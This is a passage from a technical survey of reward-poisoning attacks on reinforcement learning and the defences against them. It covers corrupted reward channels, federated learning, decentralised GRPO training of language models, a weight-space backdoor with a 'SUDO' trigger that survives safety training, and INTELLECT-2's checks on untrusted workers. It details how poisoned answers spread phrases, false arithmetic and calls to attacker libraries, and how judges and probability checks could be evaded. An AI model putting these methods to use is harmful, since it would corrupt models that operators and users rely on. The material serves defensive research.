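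All the guarantees hold only as the number of visits grows without limit, but the attacker needs only enough time to cause damage. If 100 visits to each pair take an hour and the vat overheats in ten minutes, the alarm comes too late. The proofs also allow reward noise with infinite variance, where extreme values are common enough to disturb even long averages. The averages still converge, but they may take extremely long, which could delay the alarm further.

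Finally, the environment must not change after training. If the heater wears out and actually works only half of the time, the average Bellman error moves by the same −0.42 as in the attack. Rani and Franceschetti leave detecting such changes to future research as a separate problem. *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning* treats an attack itself as a change in the dynamics that the learner perceives. An alarm therefore means that the readings no longer fit the Q-values, but operators need other evidence, such as an inspection of the heater, to determine whether the environment has changed or the readings are false.

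## Learning from rewards that may be false

A detector that compares readings with Q-values can't tell a worn-out heater from a false reading. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that a learner with only reward reports can't distinguish a changed world from a false report, however long it trains. A defence against false rewards therefore has to assume something about the attacker or use data from another source.

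### Two worlds with the same reports

In this model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the learner observes. The corruption may come from a faulty sensor, a software bug or a hijacked channel. For example, a household robot's reward sensor might short-circuit in the shower and report the maximum reward.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each minute in the shower and 0 for each minute of baking. At least two worlds fit these reports:

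| | True reward, shower | True reward, baking | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1 | 0 | accurate |
| World 2 | 0 | 1 | reversed |

The robot gets the same reports in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a share p of its time in the shower, it earns p per minute in world 1 and 1 − p in world 2. These add up to 1, so in one of the worlds it earns at most 0.5, while a robot that knew the truth would earn 1. It can guarantee 0.5 by ignoring the rewards and splitting its time equally.

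The general proof builds the same mirror image of any environment by replacing each true reward r with 1 − r and adjusting the corruption so that the reports stay the same. The learner's total true rewards over t steps in the two environments then add up to t. Every learner's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible learner.

The theorem requires every reward function and every kind of corruption to be possible. A tight limit on the size of each change rules out the mirror world, which is why Huang and Zhu could prove that small changes are harmless. Limiting the number of corrupt states helps less. Everitt and colleagues show that even with at most two corrupt states, in a task where high rewards are common and easy to reach, the average loss per step can approach 0.99 if 100 states might be corrupt. This also holds for a learner designed to account for the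 corruption and maximise the true reward, because it cannot tell which states are corrupt and may settle on one of them.

### A second report on the same state

An ordinary learner receives a report on a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check a false report against. If it can also receive reports on that state while in other states, it can check them against each other.

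Suppose two states, X and Y, each have a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states is corrupt. An ordinary learner observes a reward of 0 in X and 1 in Y. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also be 0 and 0 if Y is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if X is corrupt. If the learner instead receives a report on both states' rewards in each state, and both reports give 0 for X and 1 for Y, then those rewards must be true. Otherwise both reports would be false, which would require both states to be corrupt.

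Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The learner can find every true reward if, for each state, it gets a report from a state it knows to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the reports are false, so the majority is right. With q = 1, three reports are enough.

An attacker who controls the only network link for rewards can falsify every report, wherever the learner is, so a majority vote over those reports doesn't help. Voting works only if the reports come over separate links or from separate graders, and the attacker controls fewer than half of them. A single trusted check can take less work. If an operator measured the true reward for one minute while the robot was in the shower, the measurement would show which of the two worlds the robot is in.

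### Language models as judges of the reward channel

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests whether language models draw the right conclusion from such a check. The prompt describes a game with two options, only one of which pays a point, and a source that reports each result. The reports are accurate for four rounds. After that, the payouts may swap, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both, or neither. The model would see the same history if the payouts swapped and the source stayed honest as it would if the payouts stayed the same and the source started lying.

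The prompt then adds one verified record, for example that the true reward in round 5 was 0 and the source had reported 0. Under the rules, a source that starts lying lies in every later round, so this one comparison is enough to decide whether the source is honest or lying. The model has to answer with a single letter and can't write out any reasoning.

Each model answered 256 such prompts per situation, covering 64 versions of the game, each in four wordings. The table gives the share of correct answers. The figures in brackets are for prompts that stated directly what had happened and contained no record.

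| Situation | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest source, nothing changed | 84.4% (100%) | 61.7% (100%) | 74.2% (96.1%) |
| Honest source, payouts swapped | 75.8% (95.7%) | 41.8% (88.7%) | 52.3% (74.2%) |
| Lying source, payouts unchanged | 93.4% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 99.6% (100%) |
| Lying source, payouts swapped | 93.8% (99.2%) | 100% (100%) | 99.6% (98.0%) |

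The models caught nearly every lying source but often accused honest ones. Two details that should not matter affected accuracy on the honest cases. Both Qwen models scored 24 to 35 percentage points lower when the record concerned round 6 instead of round 5. Llama's accuracy depended more on which answer letter stood for "honest". Neither detail changed accuracy on lying sources by more than 3.5 points.

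Nik Khah discounts some of these figures. Under rules set before the main run, a result doesn't count if the model scores below 90% when the prompt states the answer, or if it scores higher with the record alone than with the record and the answer together. The rules didn't specify whether they applied to a model's average or to each situation. All three models pass on average, but the 41.8% for Qwen 72B and both of Llama's results for honest sources fail when each situation is checked separately. The paper therefore bases its main claim on the 61.7%, which means that Qwen 72B called an honest source a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed. A smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored only 62% when the prompt stated the answer, so none of its other results count.

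Correctly identifying a liar also didn't guarantee that a model would choose sensibly. In a separate prompt with the same history, the models had to pick the winner from two new options. When the Qwen models had correctly identified a liar, they still chose the option that the liar reported as the winner more than 80% of the time.

These models date from 2024 and answered in one step. A current model that reasons before answering would probably do better, but the experiment didn't include one. Operators don't need a language model for this task, since a short program can compare a record with a report without error. If they did use Qwen 72B as an alarm, and 1% of reward channels were false, 10,000 checks would produce 100 true alarms and about 3,800 false ones.

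One record is enough only because the source in the game always gives false information. Some of the attacks described earlier changed either 2% of the rewards or 0.025% of the training steps. An operator making random spot checks would need about 150 checks at 2%, and about 12,000 at 0.025%, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered reward.

### Assuming the smallest possible change

Without a trusted check, a learner can still infer something from the attacker's wish to interfere as little as possible. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, built a defence on this idea. Their learner receives a complete table of rewards, possibly poisoned, and knows where each action leads. It assumes that the attacker made the smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, that puts the target policy ahead of every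 other policy by a margin ε. It then works backwards:

1. It finds the best policy under the reported rewards. If there was an attack, this is the target policy.
2. It looks for alternatives that fall short of this policy by exactly ε, because a minimal attacker pushes a rival down that far and no further.
3. It works out every table of true rewards that such an attacker would have turned into the reported one.
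4. It chooses the policy whose worst score across all these tables is highest.

In the earlier example with one state, action A gives a reward of 1.0 and action B gives 0.8. The attacker makes the smallest change that puts B ahead by 0.1, lowering A's reward by 0.15 and raising B's by 0.15. The learner then receives 0.85 for A and 0.95 for B. Without a defence, it chooses B, whose true reward is 0.8.

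With the defence, it notices that the gap is exactly 0.1. The true rewards could then be 0.85 + x for A and 0.95 − x for B, for any x of 0 or more. If the learner chooses A with probability p, its average true reward is

0.95 − 0.1p + x(2p − 1)

If p is below 0.5, a large x makes this as low as you like. If p is 0.5 or more, the worst case is x = 0, and the learner does best with p = 0.5, choosing each action half the time. It then earns 0.9, which recovers half of the loss. The defence works here because a minimal attack adds to B exactly what it takes from A, so the average of the two rewards stays at 0.9.

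Larger tasks lead to a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. As long as the assumption holds, the policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards. In a chain of four states, the best policy scored 0.34, the attacker's target −0.42 and the defence 0.03. (The paper's caption seems to swap the target's scores under the true and the poisoned rewards.)

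If the attacker doesn't behave as the learner assumes, the defence can fail in several ways:

- **The margin is larger than expected.** The learner doesn't know ε, so it sets an upper limit. If the limit is 0.1, the attacker can use a margin of 0.11, which means changing each reward by 0.155 instead of 0.15. The learner then finds no suspicious rival, takes the rewards as genuine and chooses B. Banihashem and colleagues prove that an underestimate always has this effect.
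- **There is no attack.** If 0.85 and 0.95 are the genuine rewards, the learner still mixes the two actions and earns 0.90 instead of 0.95. A higher limit on ε protects against larger margins but makes this loss more likely.
- **The attacker only raises the target's reward.** Suppose B is really worth 0.2, and the attacker reports 1.1 for it and leaves A at 1.0. The learner mixes them and expects at least 1.05, but earns 0.6. This is better than B alone, but the guarantee no longer holds.
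- **The attacker plants a decoy.** Add an action C with a true reward of 0.3, and let the attacker report 0.80 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.85 for C. Now C is the closest rival, so the learner divides its time between B and C. It earns 0.55, less than the 0.8 it would have earned by following the attacker's policy.

Looking for a gap of *exactly* ε is also a problem for a learner that must estimate its rewards from samples. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the poisoned rewards, the defence missed some suppressed alternatives and its scores fell, though they stayed above the undefended learner's. A looser tolerance helped with noisy rewards but can cause false matches when there is no noise.

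### Limiting the total amount of tampering

Other algorithms make no assumption about the attacker's goal but assume that the total amount of tampering, C, is limited. Reversing every reward would make C very large, so a small C rules out that attack. The algorithms don't need the value of C in advance.

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) set out to design learners whose performance declines gradually as C grows. There, C is the number of corrupted episodes, and the regret over T episodes can grow like C√T + C². Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, measured C by the size of the changes to rewards and transition probabilities, and removed the product of C and √T. A swapped action counts as a changed transition. They gave two algorithms, for attackers of different strength:

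- BARBAR-RL is for an attacker who has to decide on the tampering before he sees which policy the learner will use in an episode. It never rules out a policy for good. It tries bad-looking policies less often, and its later phases are longer, so they dilute early false data. If the attacker changes only rewards, the regret grows like √T + C.
- BrutePolicyElimination-RL is for an attacker who sees each action first. It does drop policies permanently, but only if they look so bad that tampering of about √(HT) couldn't explain it, where H is the number of steps in an episode. Its regret grows like √T + C².

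A man-in-the-middle attacker can read the action before changing the reward, so the bound with C² applies. Rangi and colleagues attribute this bound to BARBAR-RL, but the original paper gives it for the other algorithm.

A regret bound is empty once it reaches the most that any learner could lose. If an episode is worth at most 1, that is T. Setting all constants to 1, the guarantee becomes empty when

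√T + C² = T, or C = √(T − √T)

For 10,000 episodes, this gives:

| Total tampering C | Average per episode | Bound on regret | Share of the largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 200 | 2% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 2,600 | 26% |
| 99.5 | about 0.01 | 10,000 | 100% |

So the guarantee does not cover an attacker who changes the rewards by an average of one hundredth per episode. Over a million episodes, the limit on total corruption rises to about 1,000, but the average per episode falls to a thousandth. Over 10,000 episodes, the √T + C bound would remain informative up to C = 9,900, and the 2019 bound up to about 62 corrupted episodes. The earlier estimate for the combined attack on actions and rewards was a total of about 500 over the same number of episodes, several times what the C² bound can cover.

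The real constants are much larger than 1. The bound from Chen and colleagues multiplies √T by a factor that depends on the number of states, actions and steps. For ten states, five actions and ten steps, the size of the task that Liu and Lai simulated, the factor is about 350,000. Even without tampering, and ignoring logarithms, the bound guarantees nothing until training has lasted 1.25 billion episodes.

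The computing time also grows with the number of policies, and a task of this size has 5¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. The paper leaves an efficient algorithm as an open problem, so for now these bounds mainly show what is possible in principle.

### Filtering out unusual rewards

Discarding rewards that look wrong is a defence that needs far fewer resources. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) tests it on a simulated wireless network. A transmitter sends radio signals to its receivers through a panel on a building, whose elements reflect the signal and can also amplify it. The learner controls the transmitter's beam and the panel, and its reward is mainly the combined data rate.

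The attacker waits until the learner's recent rewards exceed a threshold, which he takes as a sign that it is doing well. He then either reverses the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1. A higher threshold led to fewer interventions and less damage. At a threshold of 1.8, scaling the rewards did more harm than reversing them.

The defence has four steps:

1. The learner collects ten rewards before any tampering begins, and calculates their mean and standard deviation.
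2. It clips each later reward to the range from −2 to 2.
3. If the clipped reward is more than two standard deviations from the mean, it discards the whole transition.
4. Otherwise, it stores the transition and updates the mean and standard deviation.

In simulations averaged over ten runs, the attack that reversed rewards left the undefended learner with a poor policy, while the defended learner kept a higher and steadier data rate. A stricter filter with a limit of one standard deviation also worked. Tashman and Cherkaoui plot the recovery but give no numbers, so it's hard to say how much of the lost performance the defence restored.

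Such a filter also catches reversed rewards easily. Suppose the accepted rewards have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the filter accepts anything from 0.6 to 1.4. A reward of 1.0 that arrives as −1.0 passes the clipping step, but the filter rejects it. If the attacker multiplies the reward by 0.7 instead, the filter accepts it. Enough rewards like this would lower the mean, and the attacker could then send even lower ones. The authors expect their method to handle other kinds of manipulation, but they report results only for reversed rewards.

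Discarding data has drawbacks too. This attacker interferes when the learner is doing well, so the filter removes many of the steps the learner most needs to learn from. The filter also rejects some genuine rewards. If genuine rewards follow a bell curve, a limit of two standard deviations removes about 5% of them, and a limit of one removes about 32%. A learner that suddenly finds a much better policy could lose the rewards that show the improvement.

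The ten clean rewards at the start serve as the trusted check. The simulation is designed to keep them clean, but on a real link the attacker may be present from the first message. A filter that starts from the attacker's rewards would accept more of them and could reject the true ones.

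## Poisoned contributions in federated learning and decentralised GRPO

A worker with its own valid key can train on false data and still send a result that passes authentication. In federated reinforcement learning, workers exchange policies, and a dishonest worker can train its policy on false rewards. In decentralised training of language models, workers exchange answers and each receiver calculates the rewards itself, so an attacker has to cause harm through answers whose rewards are correct.

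### One dishonest participant in an average

In federated learning, participants keep their data to themselves and share only the models they train on it. Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024), in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, studied a system that repeats three steps:

1. A server sends every participant the current policy.
2. Each participant trains the policy for a few steps in its own copy of the task.
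3. The participants send back their new policies, and the server averages them.

The server never receives the rewards, so it can't check whether they fall within the expected range. An attacker could buy a participating device and feed false signals to its sensors.

In each training step, the attacker collects genuine rewards, calculates how the learner's objective depends on each one, and shifts them in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. The size of the shift, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is fixed at ε. With ε = 1 and 300 rewards, an even shift would change each reward by only 0.058.

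If the participants also share a critic, the attacker trains two. He sends the server the one trained on the false rewards and keeps the one trained on the true rewards to work out which changes do the most harm.

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on standard control tasks, including CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Training lasted 200 rounds. With ε = 1, a single attacker could spoil the shared policy in systems of up to three or four participants, depending on the task. In larger systems, the honest participants' policies outweighed the attacker's.

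Adding participants doesn't help if the attackers' share stays the same. On CartPole, with a quarter of participants malicious, the attack kept working as the system grew from 4 participants to 100. With ε = 100, a single attacker could affect a system of 100 participants. Spread evenly over 300 rewards, this ε changes each reward by 5.8, while CartPole's true reward is 1 per step. A learner with access to those rewards would easily reject them, but they stay on the attacker's own device.

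As a defence, the server ran each submitted policy for ten episodes and weighted it by its average score. Policies that score 300 and 100 would get weights of 75% and 25%. In tests with two participants, this reduced the damage on CartPole, Hopper and Walker2d but failed on HalfCheetah, possibly because HalfCheetah's scores can be negative. If the policies score −100 and −300, dividing each by the total of −400 gives weights of 25% and 75%, so the worse policy counts for more. The defence also only works if the server has a trustworthy copy of the task.

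Other averaging rules check for updates that differ suspiciously from the rest. In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) found that existing rules of this kind fail against an attack that changes the direction of the combined update as much as possible. Earlier attacks were designed to increase the update's size.

### How GRPO scores an answer

These rules compare lists of numbers, so they don't apply to workers that exchange text. *Hail to the Thief*, a paper from November 2025, studies a system of such workers that uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method for language models.

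In GRPO, a model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a reward function scores each one. For a maths problem, the reward might be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The advantage of an answer with reward r is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Like A3C, GRPO favours answers with a positive advantage, but it needs no critic because it compares each answer with the others in its group.

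*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) considers several workers, each with its own copy of a model. The workers generate answers and send them to one another, then each worker scores all the answers and updates its own model. Answers are much smaller than gradients or weights, so this method suits machines with different owners and slow connections. Two of the paper's authors work at Gensyn, which runs such a network, RL Swarm.

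Suppose a customer buys two laptops at $600 each and four phones at $400 each, and pays with $3,000. The correct change is $200. Four workers each give one answer, and the dishonest worker's answer starts with an irrelevant phrase.

| Answer | Opening words | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dishonest) | "All hail to the thief" | 200 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 2 | normal | 600 | 0 | −0.58 |
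| 3 | normal | 1,400 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | normal | 1,800 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73. Nobody has falsified a reward, and every honest worker that scores these answers will get the same numbers.

### Why the phrase spreads

GRPO multiplies the update for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response by the same advantage. The reward function checks only the final answer, so the tokens in "All hail to the thief" get the same credit as those in the arithmetic.

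The attacker's phrase may even be reinforced more strongly than words the model already favours. The update increases the logarithm of each token's probability p, which pushes up the token's raw score in the network in proportion to 1 − p. If the model already begins 90% of its answers with "The", the factor for "The" is 0.1. For a word it almost never starts with, the factor is nearly 1. In ordinary GRPO, a model rarely trains on such words because it rarely writes them. Here the attacker supplies them in every iteration, and the honest model learns from the attacker's answers as though it had written them.

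This still happens when an honest worker also answers correctly. If answer 2 were correct, the advantages would be 1, 1, −1 and −1. The normal opening would get 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in total, and the phrase would still get +1. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the phrase's total is positive whenever the poisoned answers score higher on average than the honest ones.

Once all the answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero, so the group no longer changes the model. But a phrase the model has already learned won't disappear, because answers with and without the phrase earn the same reward.

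### Shared prompts and chosen prompts

Decentralised GRPO can divide the work horizontally or vertically. In the horizontal case, all workers answer the same prompts, and each contributes some of the answers in each group. In the vertical case, each worker chooses its own prompts and writes whole groups of answers to them.

The main experiments used four workers, one of them malicious, and 32 prompts per iteration with 12 answers each. The malicious worker supplied 96 of the 384 answers in each iteration. With shared prompts, these were 3 of the 12 answers to every prompt, while with chosen prompts they were all 12 answers to 8 prompts.

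Choosing the prompts gives him control over the comparison as well. If he made all 12 answers correct, their advantages would be zero and nobody would learn anything. He therefore adds some deliberately bad answers. If a share p of the group is poisoned and correct, and the rest earn nothing, each poisoned answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). Multiplying by p gives their combined effect:

√(p(1 − p))

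This is highest, at 0.5, when half the answers are poisoned. It is still 0.4 when only one fifth are poisoned, so the attacker gets 80% of the maximum effect.

When workers share prompts, the attacker's influence depends on honest workers making mistakes, so it shrinks as they improve. In a simulation where honest answers earned an average reward of 0.4, a small share of poisoned answers still had a strong effect.

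### Four attacks on small models

Blagoev and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, using a general version for school maths problems and a coding version for problems that the model solves by writing Python. They ran four attacks:

| Attack | What the poisoned answers contain | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase | "All hail to the thief" in the reasoning | nearly all answers contained the phrase within about 20 iterations |
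| False equation | 2 + 2 = 5 or 2 × 2 = 5 | more than 50% of relevant answers contained the error after 20 iterations |
| Code injection | calls to a library the attacker could own | programs called the library, and average rewards fell markedly |
| Denial of service | correct but needlessly long solutions | answers became longer |

The figure for the phrase comes from Gensyn's own account, *Hail to the Thief*. The paper reports a success rate of up to 100% within 50 iterations for its attacks in general.

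For the false equation, the attacker used only problems whose solutions add 2 and 2, because such sums are rare in the maths dataset. For each problem, the attacker submitted six answers containing the error, with full reward, and six random answers with minimal reward. The total over 20 iterations was only 960 poisoned answers.

Honest models carried the false result 2 + 2 = 5 into later reasoning steps, and their accuracy fell sharply on problems that involve 2 + 2. Their accuracy on other problems hardly changed, so an operator who looked only at the overall score could easily miss the attack. The attack's success rate also leaves out some damage because it counts only answers of 5. Early in training, one model wrote that 2 + 2 = 3, which counted as a failed attack.

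Code injection works well with shared prompts because every group can contain a poisoned program. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the honest model's program ran the line hidden in one of the library's functions. Some programs imported the library without using it or called a function it didn't contain, and these didn't count. This measure is strict because Python runs a module's top-level code on import, so an attacker who owned the library could put the harmful code there without needing the model to call anything.

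In tests on models with 3 billion parameters, attack success rates exceeded 50% after 20 iterations, though most attacks took longer to work because the honest models made fewer mistakes. Code injection did less well on these models, perhaps because they corrected the behaviour quickly, while denial of service did much better. These models are very small by current standards, so the results don't establish how a large one would respond. The simulation suggests that the honest workers' error rate on the training problems strongly affects how well the attacks work, and operators tend to pick problems that their model often gets wrong.

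### When the attacker doesn't know the answers

These attacks require poisoned answers that earn a high reward. If a poisoned answer is wrong and an honest one is right, the phrase gets a negative advantage and the models learn to avoid it. Blagoev and colleagues assume that the attackers can get a correct answer to every prompt, whether from the dataset, the internet or a model that already does the task well.

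The assumption is fairly easy to meet in this kind of system. A worker needs the reference answer to score another worker's answer to a maths problem, so if every worker calculates rewards, the attacker already has the reference answer. If the reward comes from running tests on a program, the attacker can generate many programs and send only the ones that pass.

A designer could keep the reference answers on a separate server that returns only scores. With shared prompts, the attacker would then need to be right more often than the honest workers. If the honest workers solve 40% of the problems, an attacker whose model solves 70% would still spread his phrase, but more slowly than one with all the answers. An attacker whose model is no better than the honest workers' would gain little, since the phrase would appear about as often in wrong answers as in right ones.

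Hiding the references is less effective if workers choose their own prompts. The attacker can choose only problems he is sure he can solve and fill the rest of each group with wrong answers. The false-equation attack needs only a small set of solved problems.

### Checking token probabilities

If all workers hold the same model, a receiver can check whether that model could have generated an incoming answer. The receiver runs the text through its own copy once to get the probability of every token, which takes much less computation than generating an answer. Workers usually sample only from the most probable tokens at each position. If they sample from the top ten and an answer contains a token ranked 5,000th, the answer can't be genuine.

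For maths problems, Blagoev and colleagues measured the share of poisoned answers that this check and a judge model caught over 20 iterations. The remaining answers got through:

| Defence | Poisoned answers accepted, irrelevant phrase | Poisoned answers accepted, false equation |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0% | 78.5% |
| Judge model | 8.3% | 4.8% |

The check should accept nearly every honest answer, because an honest worker samples from the same probabilities that the receiver calculates. Small numerical differences between machines could still put a borderline token outside the permitted set.

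The check tests whether the model *could* have written each token. It caught every answer with the irrelevant phrase because a maths model would almost never write it. It missed most of the false equations because a small model may well have "5" among its likely continuations of "2 + 2 =". With a shared random seed and exactly reproducible arithmetic, a receiver could instead recompute which token the worker should have chosen.

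The check also has to work from the start. If a few poisoned answers get through and the model begins to learn the phrase, the phrase becomes more probable, so later answers containing it are more likely to pass. If the workers hold different models, a low probability may only mean that the answer came from a model with a different style.

### A second model as judge

For workers with different models, the researchers used a separate language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as a judge. For maths answers, they prompted it to examine every sentence and calculation, write a short criticism and then accept or reject the answer. A rejected answer gets a reward of 0, even if its final result is correct.

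A reward of 0 usually gives a poisoned answer a negative advantage, so the models learn to avoid the phrase, whereas removing the answer would only keep them from learning it. The judge therefore doesn't have to be perfect when the workers share prompts. If it accepts 8.3% of the poisoned answers, these earn 0.083 on average, and the models would still learn to avoid the phrase if honest workers earn 0.4. But if honest workers solve only 5% of the problems at the start of training, the poisoned answers score higher on average and the phrase can spread.

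With chosen prompts, the attacker's answers don't compete with honest ones. Suppose he again submits six poisoned answers and six worthless ones, and the judge accepts each poisoned answer with a probability of 4.8%, independently of the others. In about 74% of groups, it rejects all six, so every reward is 0 and the group has no effect. If it accepts exactly one, that answer has an advantage of 3.32 and the five rejected ones have −0.30 each, for a net push of 1.81 towards the false equation. The average push over all groups is about 0.49, compared with 6 without the judge. The judge therefore reduces the attacker's influence by about 92% but doesn't reverse it. Honest workers' answers to other prompts may reverse it.

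The judge also slowed the honest models' learning. It probably rejected some of their correct answers, which GRPO then treated like mistakes. Such rejections matter most early in training, when correct answers are rare and the model has little else to learn from.

The results also depended on how the judge was set up. It did poorly on some tasks when it had to decide without writing a criticism first, and when it always chose the most probable next token. With too much randomness in its choice of tokens, it let attacks through by chance. An 8-billion-parameter judge is also much stronger than the models being trained. Operators training a frontier model may not have a better model to use as a judge.

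The alternative of letting each model judge the answers it receives failed in the experiments. The models were at first too weak to judge coherently, and they ended up accepting every answer. GRPO rewarded them for high-scoring answers, and nothing rewarded them for rejecting malicious ones.

A penalty for drifting from the original model, a standard option in GRPO, also gave very little protection and slowed normal learning. Discarding answers with unusually high rewards would be worse, because it would remove the correct answers that honest workers rarely produce early in training.

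### Correct answers that are too long

Neither defence stops the denial-of-service attack. The July 2026 version of *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2026) claims that the two defences prevent every other attack. Gensyn had earlier claimed less, reporting that it had not managed to make the judge work on code.

A long, correct solution can pass the probability check because the model might plausibly write each of its steps. It can also pass the judge, which is instructed to reject errors and irrelevant or malicious content but is given no limit on length. For example, if a solution works out the price of two laptops, checks it by addition and then checks the addition, every step is correct and relevant to the question.

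The harm is mostly delay, because a model that writes three times as many tokens takes roughly three times as long to answer. In the main experiments, a cap of 1,024 tokens on the prompt and answer together limited the damage. Raising the cap to 1,280 and 1,536 tokens didn't make the answers much longer.

A reward that falls with length would work against the attack directly, since the attacker's answers would score below short, correct ones. However, hard problems need long solutions, and a strict penalty would teach the model to skip necessary steps. Ideally, a grader would score each token separately, so that a model could learn from the useful part of an answer without the padding or the phrase. Such a grader would need to understand the task extremely well, and Blagoev and colleagues consider it impractical.

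### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The attackers in these experiments didn't try to evade the defences. Evading the judge seems quite feasible, because the attacker's answer becomes part of the judge's input. He could add text that makes the judge accept it (jailbreaking). Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such an adaptive attack to future work.

The probability check is even easier for an adaptive attacker to exploit. He holds the same model as everyone else, so he can run the check on his own answers and rewrite them until they pass. He would not be able to use a fixed nonsense phrase, but he could still introduce many plausible errors. The false equation was accepted 78.5% of the time even though the attacker had not tried to pass the check.

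The researchers also raise the possibility of an attack with no visible malicious content. In subliminal learning, a model picks up traits from another model's seemingly harmless output. If this worked in decentralised GRPO, a judge would have nothing to flag.

Work from 2026 has not settled these questions. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO essentially robust to poisoned preference data (false human judgements about which answer is better), because GRPO with rule-based rewards doesn't use such data. The paper cites the decentralised attack but sets it aside, since the paper assumes a central training system with a trustworthy operator. Its conclusion can be right even though decentralised GRPO is vulnerable, because that vulnerability comes from accepting answers from strangers.

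*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who holds only part of the model. The workers split a model of about a billion parameters into four parts, so each holds a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next. The attacker controls the second part and sees neither the prompts nor the finished text.

Before the joint training, the attacker copies the model and trains his part of the copy to answer dangerous requests that contain the word "SUDO". He subtracts the original weights from the new ones and, during the joint training, adds a tenth of this difference to his part every 25 steps. The finished model answered 94% of unsafe prompts that contained the trigger, compared with about 20% for a model trained without the attack. After further safety training, the trigger still worked on more than 60% of these prompts.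 When the attacker added the whole difference at the start, the same safety training removed the backdoor.

The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no rewards. Ersoy and colleagues expect the attack to work in reinforcement learning too, but they didn't test this, and the only defence they tested was the safety training. Filtering the training answers wouldn't remove this backdoor, because the attacker adds it directly to the weights.

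## Checking untrusted workers in INTELLECT-2

In the INTELLECT-2 run, the company Prime Intellect trained a language model with 32 billion parameters. Volunteers downloaded the model and generated answers for GRPO, but they never sent any weights back. Only trusted machines updated the weights, so volunteers could not tamper with them directly. Almost anyone could join, since a machine with four RTX 3090 graphics cards was sufficient, according to the launch announcement, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2*. The paper *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company decided which answers to train on.

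### The path of a rollout

1. The trainer publishes new weights, about 62 GB, through relay servers. Each worker compares a hash of its download with the trainer's hash, so that a corrupted copy doesn't get an honest worker into trouble.
2. The worker asks a server which training step still needs answers and calculates from a formula which prompts to use.
3. It generates the answers, grades them and adds a proof of its computation.
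4. It uploads everything in one file.
5. A trusted validator checks the file. If it passes, the trainer can use it. If it fails, the system expels the worker and "slashes" it, which in such networks usually means confiscating a deposit.

The worker therefore calculates the reward itself by comparing maths answers with reference answers and running tests on programs. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Jaghouar and colleagues describe only one check on the reward, which confirms that it lies within a set range.

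Suppose a worker honestly generates 16 answers to a prompt, and 4 are correct. The correct answers should have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If the worker swaps the 0 and 1 rewards, the correct answers get −1.73 and the wrong ones 0.58, so training teaches the model to avoid correct answers. Every reward is still 0 or 1, and the text and the proof are genuine.

The permitted range can't be very tight either, because the full reward also subtracts 0.0003 for each token by which an answer misses a requested length. If the prompt asks for 2,000 tokens and the answer runs to the limit of about 32,000, the penalty is about 9, so genuine totals can range from about −9 to 1.

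A validator could close most of this gap with little computation by comparing the answer with the reference again or rerunning the tests. Jaghouar and colleagues don't mention this. They had the trainer recalculate the probability of every token because the workers' figures were numerically unstable. This also left workers with one fewer number to falsify.

### What the worker commits to

The proof uses TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), a method for checking that someone ran a particular model at a particular precision. A language model passes each token through many layers. The last layer produces a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which the model uses to calculate the probabilities for the next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 entries. A different model or prompt produces different entries.

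An ordinary hash of the list would be useless. Graphics cards add numbers in different orders and round differently, and two nearly equal lists have completely different hashes. TOPLOC instead allows an approximate comparison:

1. After every 32 tokens, the worker picks the 128 entries of the hidden state that are largest in size.
2. It notes the position and value of each.
3. It calculates a polynomial that passes through these 128 points. Two points determine a straight line, and in the same way 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients.
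4. It stores the coefficients and one further number needed for decoding, 258 bytes in all.

The worker would need 768 bytes to store the positions and values directly, and 262,000 bytes to store the full hidden states for 32 tokens. The polynomial uses whole numbers, so it adds no rounding errors.

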